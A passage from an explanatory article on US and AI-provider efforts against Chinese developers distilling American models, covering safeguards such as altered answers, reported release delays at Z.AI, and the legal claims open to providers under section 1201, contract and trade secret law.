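The US agencies recommended much the same approach, including deliberately altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A distiller might then train on flawed material without knowing it. An honest customer suspected by mistake, such as a design firm that sends thousands of similar requests while testing a chip, might also receive flawed answers unknowingly. Anthropic says its safeguards should not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it has not published how often it suspects the wrong people. Students and young companies also face the extra identity checks, and they may have little paperwork to show.

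In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (May 2026), Uren doubted that the US government's plans would frighten Chinese developers. The first public sign that the providers' own measures were working came in November, when Z.AI did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, as planned. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled models.

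This evidence is thin. Only one person, who was unnamed, linked Z.AI's delay to the safeguards, and new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips took effect the same month. When Moonshot warned that its releases might come half as often, it was referring to the loss of computing power, not distillation. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and said a new design let the model match others about three to four times its size.

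If the safeguards did delay GLM-5.5, they did so by denying Z.AI new answers. They could not remove what its existing models had learned, just as the chip design lawsuits did not take back finished designs. But an AI developer may need new answers more often than a chip company needs a new design tool, because its competitors keep improving. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

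### Whether the law can help

Section 1201 let Synopsys and Cadence sue over counterfeit keys without proving their losses. AI providers are in a weaker legal position because distillation is not illegal in itself. AsiaOne reports only that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three developers of violating "corporate law", but in the passage Fortune quoted, Anthropic mentioned only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

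A provider could try to use section 1201 against people who evade a regional ban, by arguing that the ban is a technical control on access to its copyrighted software. If the servers that check its customers' accounts are in the United States, the provider could show more easily than Cadence that the control is located there. But unlike a counterfeit key, a fraudulent account usually has a genuine password that the provider issued, so a court might not regard logging in with it as circumvention.

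Even if a court did, the developer would be liable for how it gained access, not for the training that followed. A company with a legitimate account does not circumvent anything by saving answers and training on them. The provider would also struggle to claim copyright in the answers, because American copyright law requires a human author.

That leaves breach of contract as the simplest claim. The provider would normally have to show how much it had lost, which is difficult when nobody knows how much distillation contributed to a competitor's model. Section 1201, by contrast, sets minimum damages of $200 for each act, which would come to $3.2 billion for 16 million exchanges if a court counted each exchange separately. A developer that bought access from a reseller could argue that it never accepted the provider's terms. Yunjing made a similar argument about pirated Cadence software and lost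 at an early stage, but only one judge has considered that case.

Trade secret law is another possible basis for a claim. The main federal statute allows reverse engineering, such as studying a product to learn how it works, but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A provider might therefore have a better case against a company that lied to get an account than against an ordinary customer. It would still have to show that the model's answers revealed a secret, which may be hard because it gives answers to paying customers every day.

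A judgment would also be hard to enforce in China without official cooperation. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.
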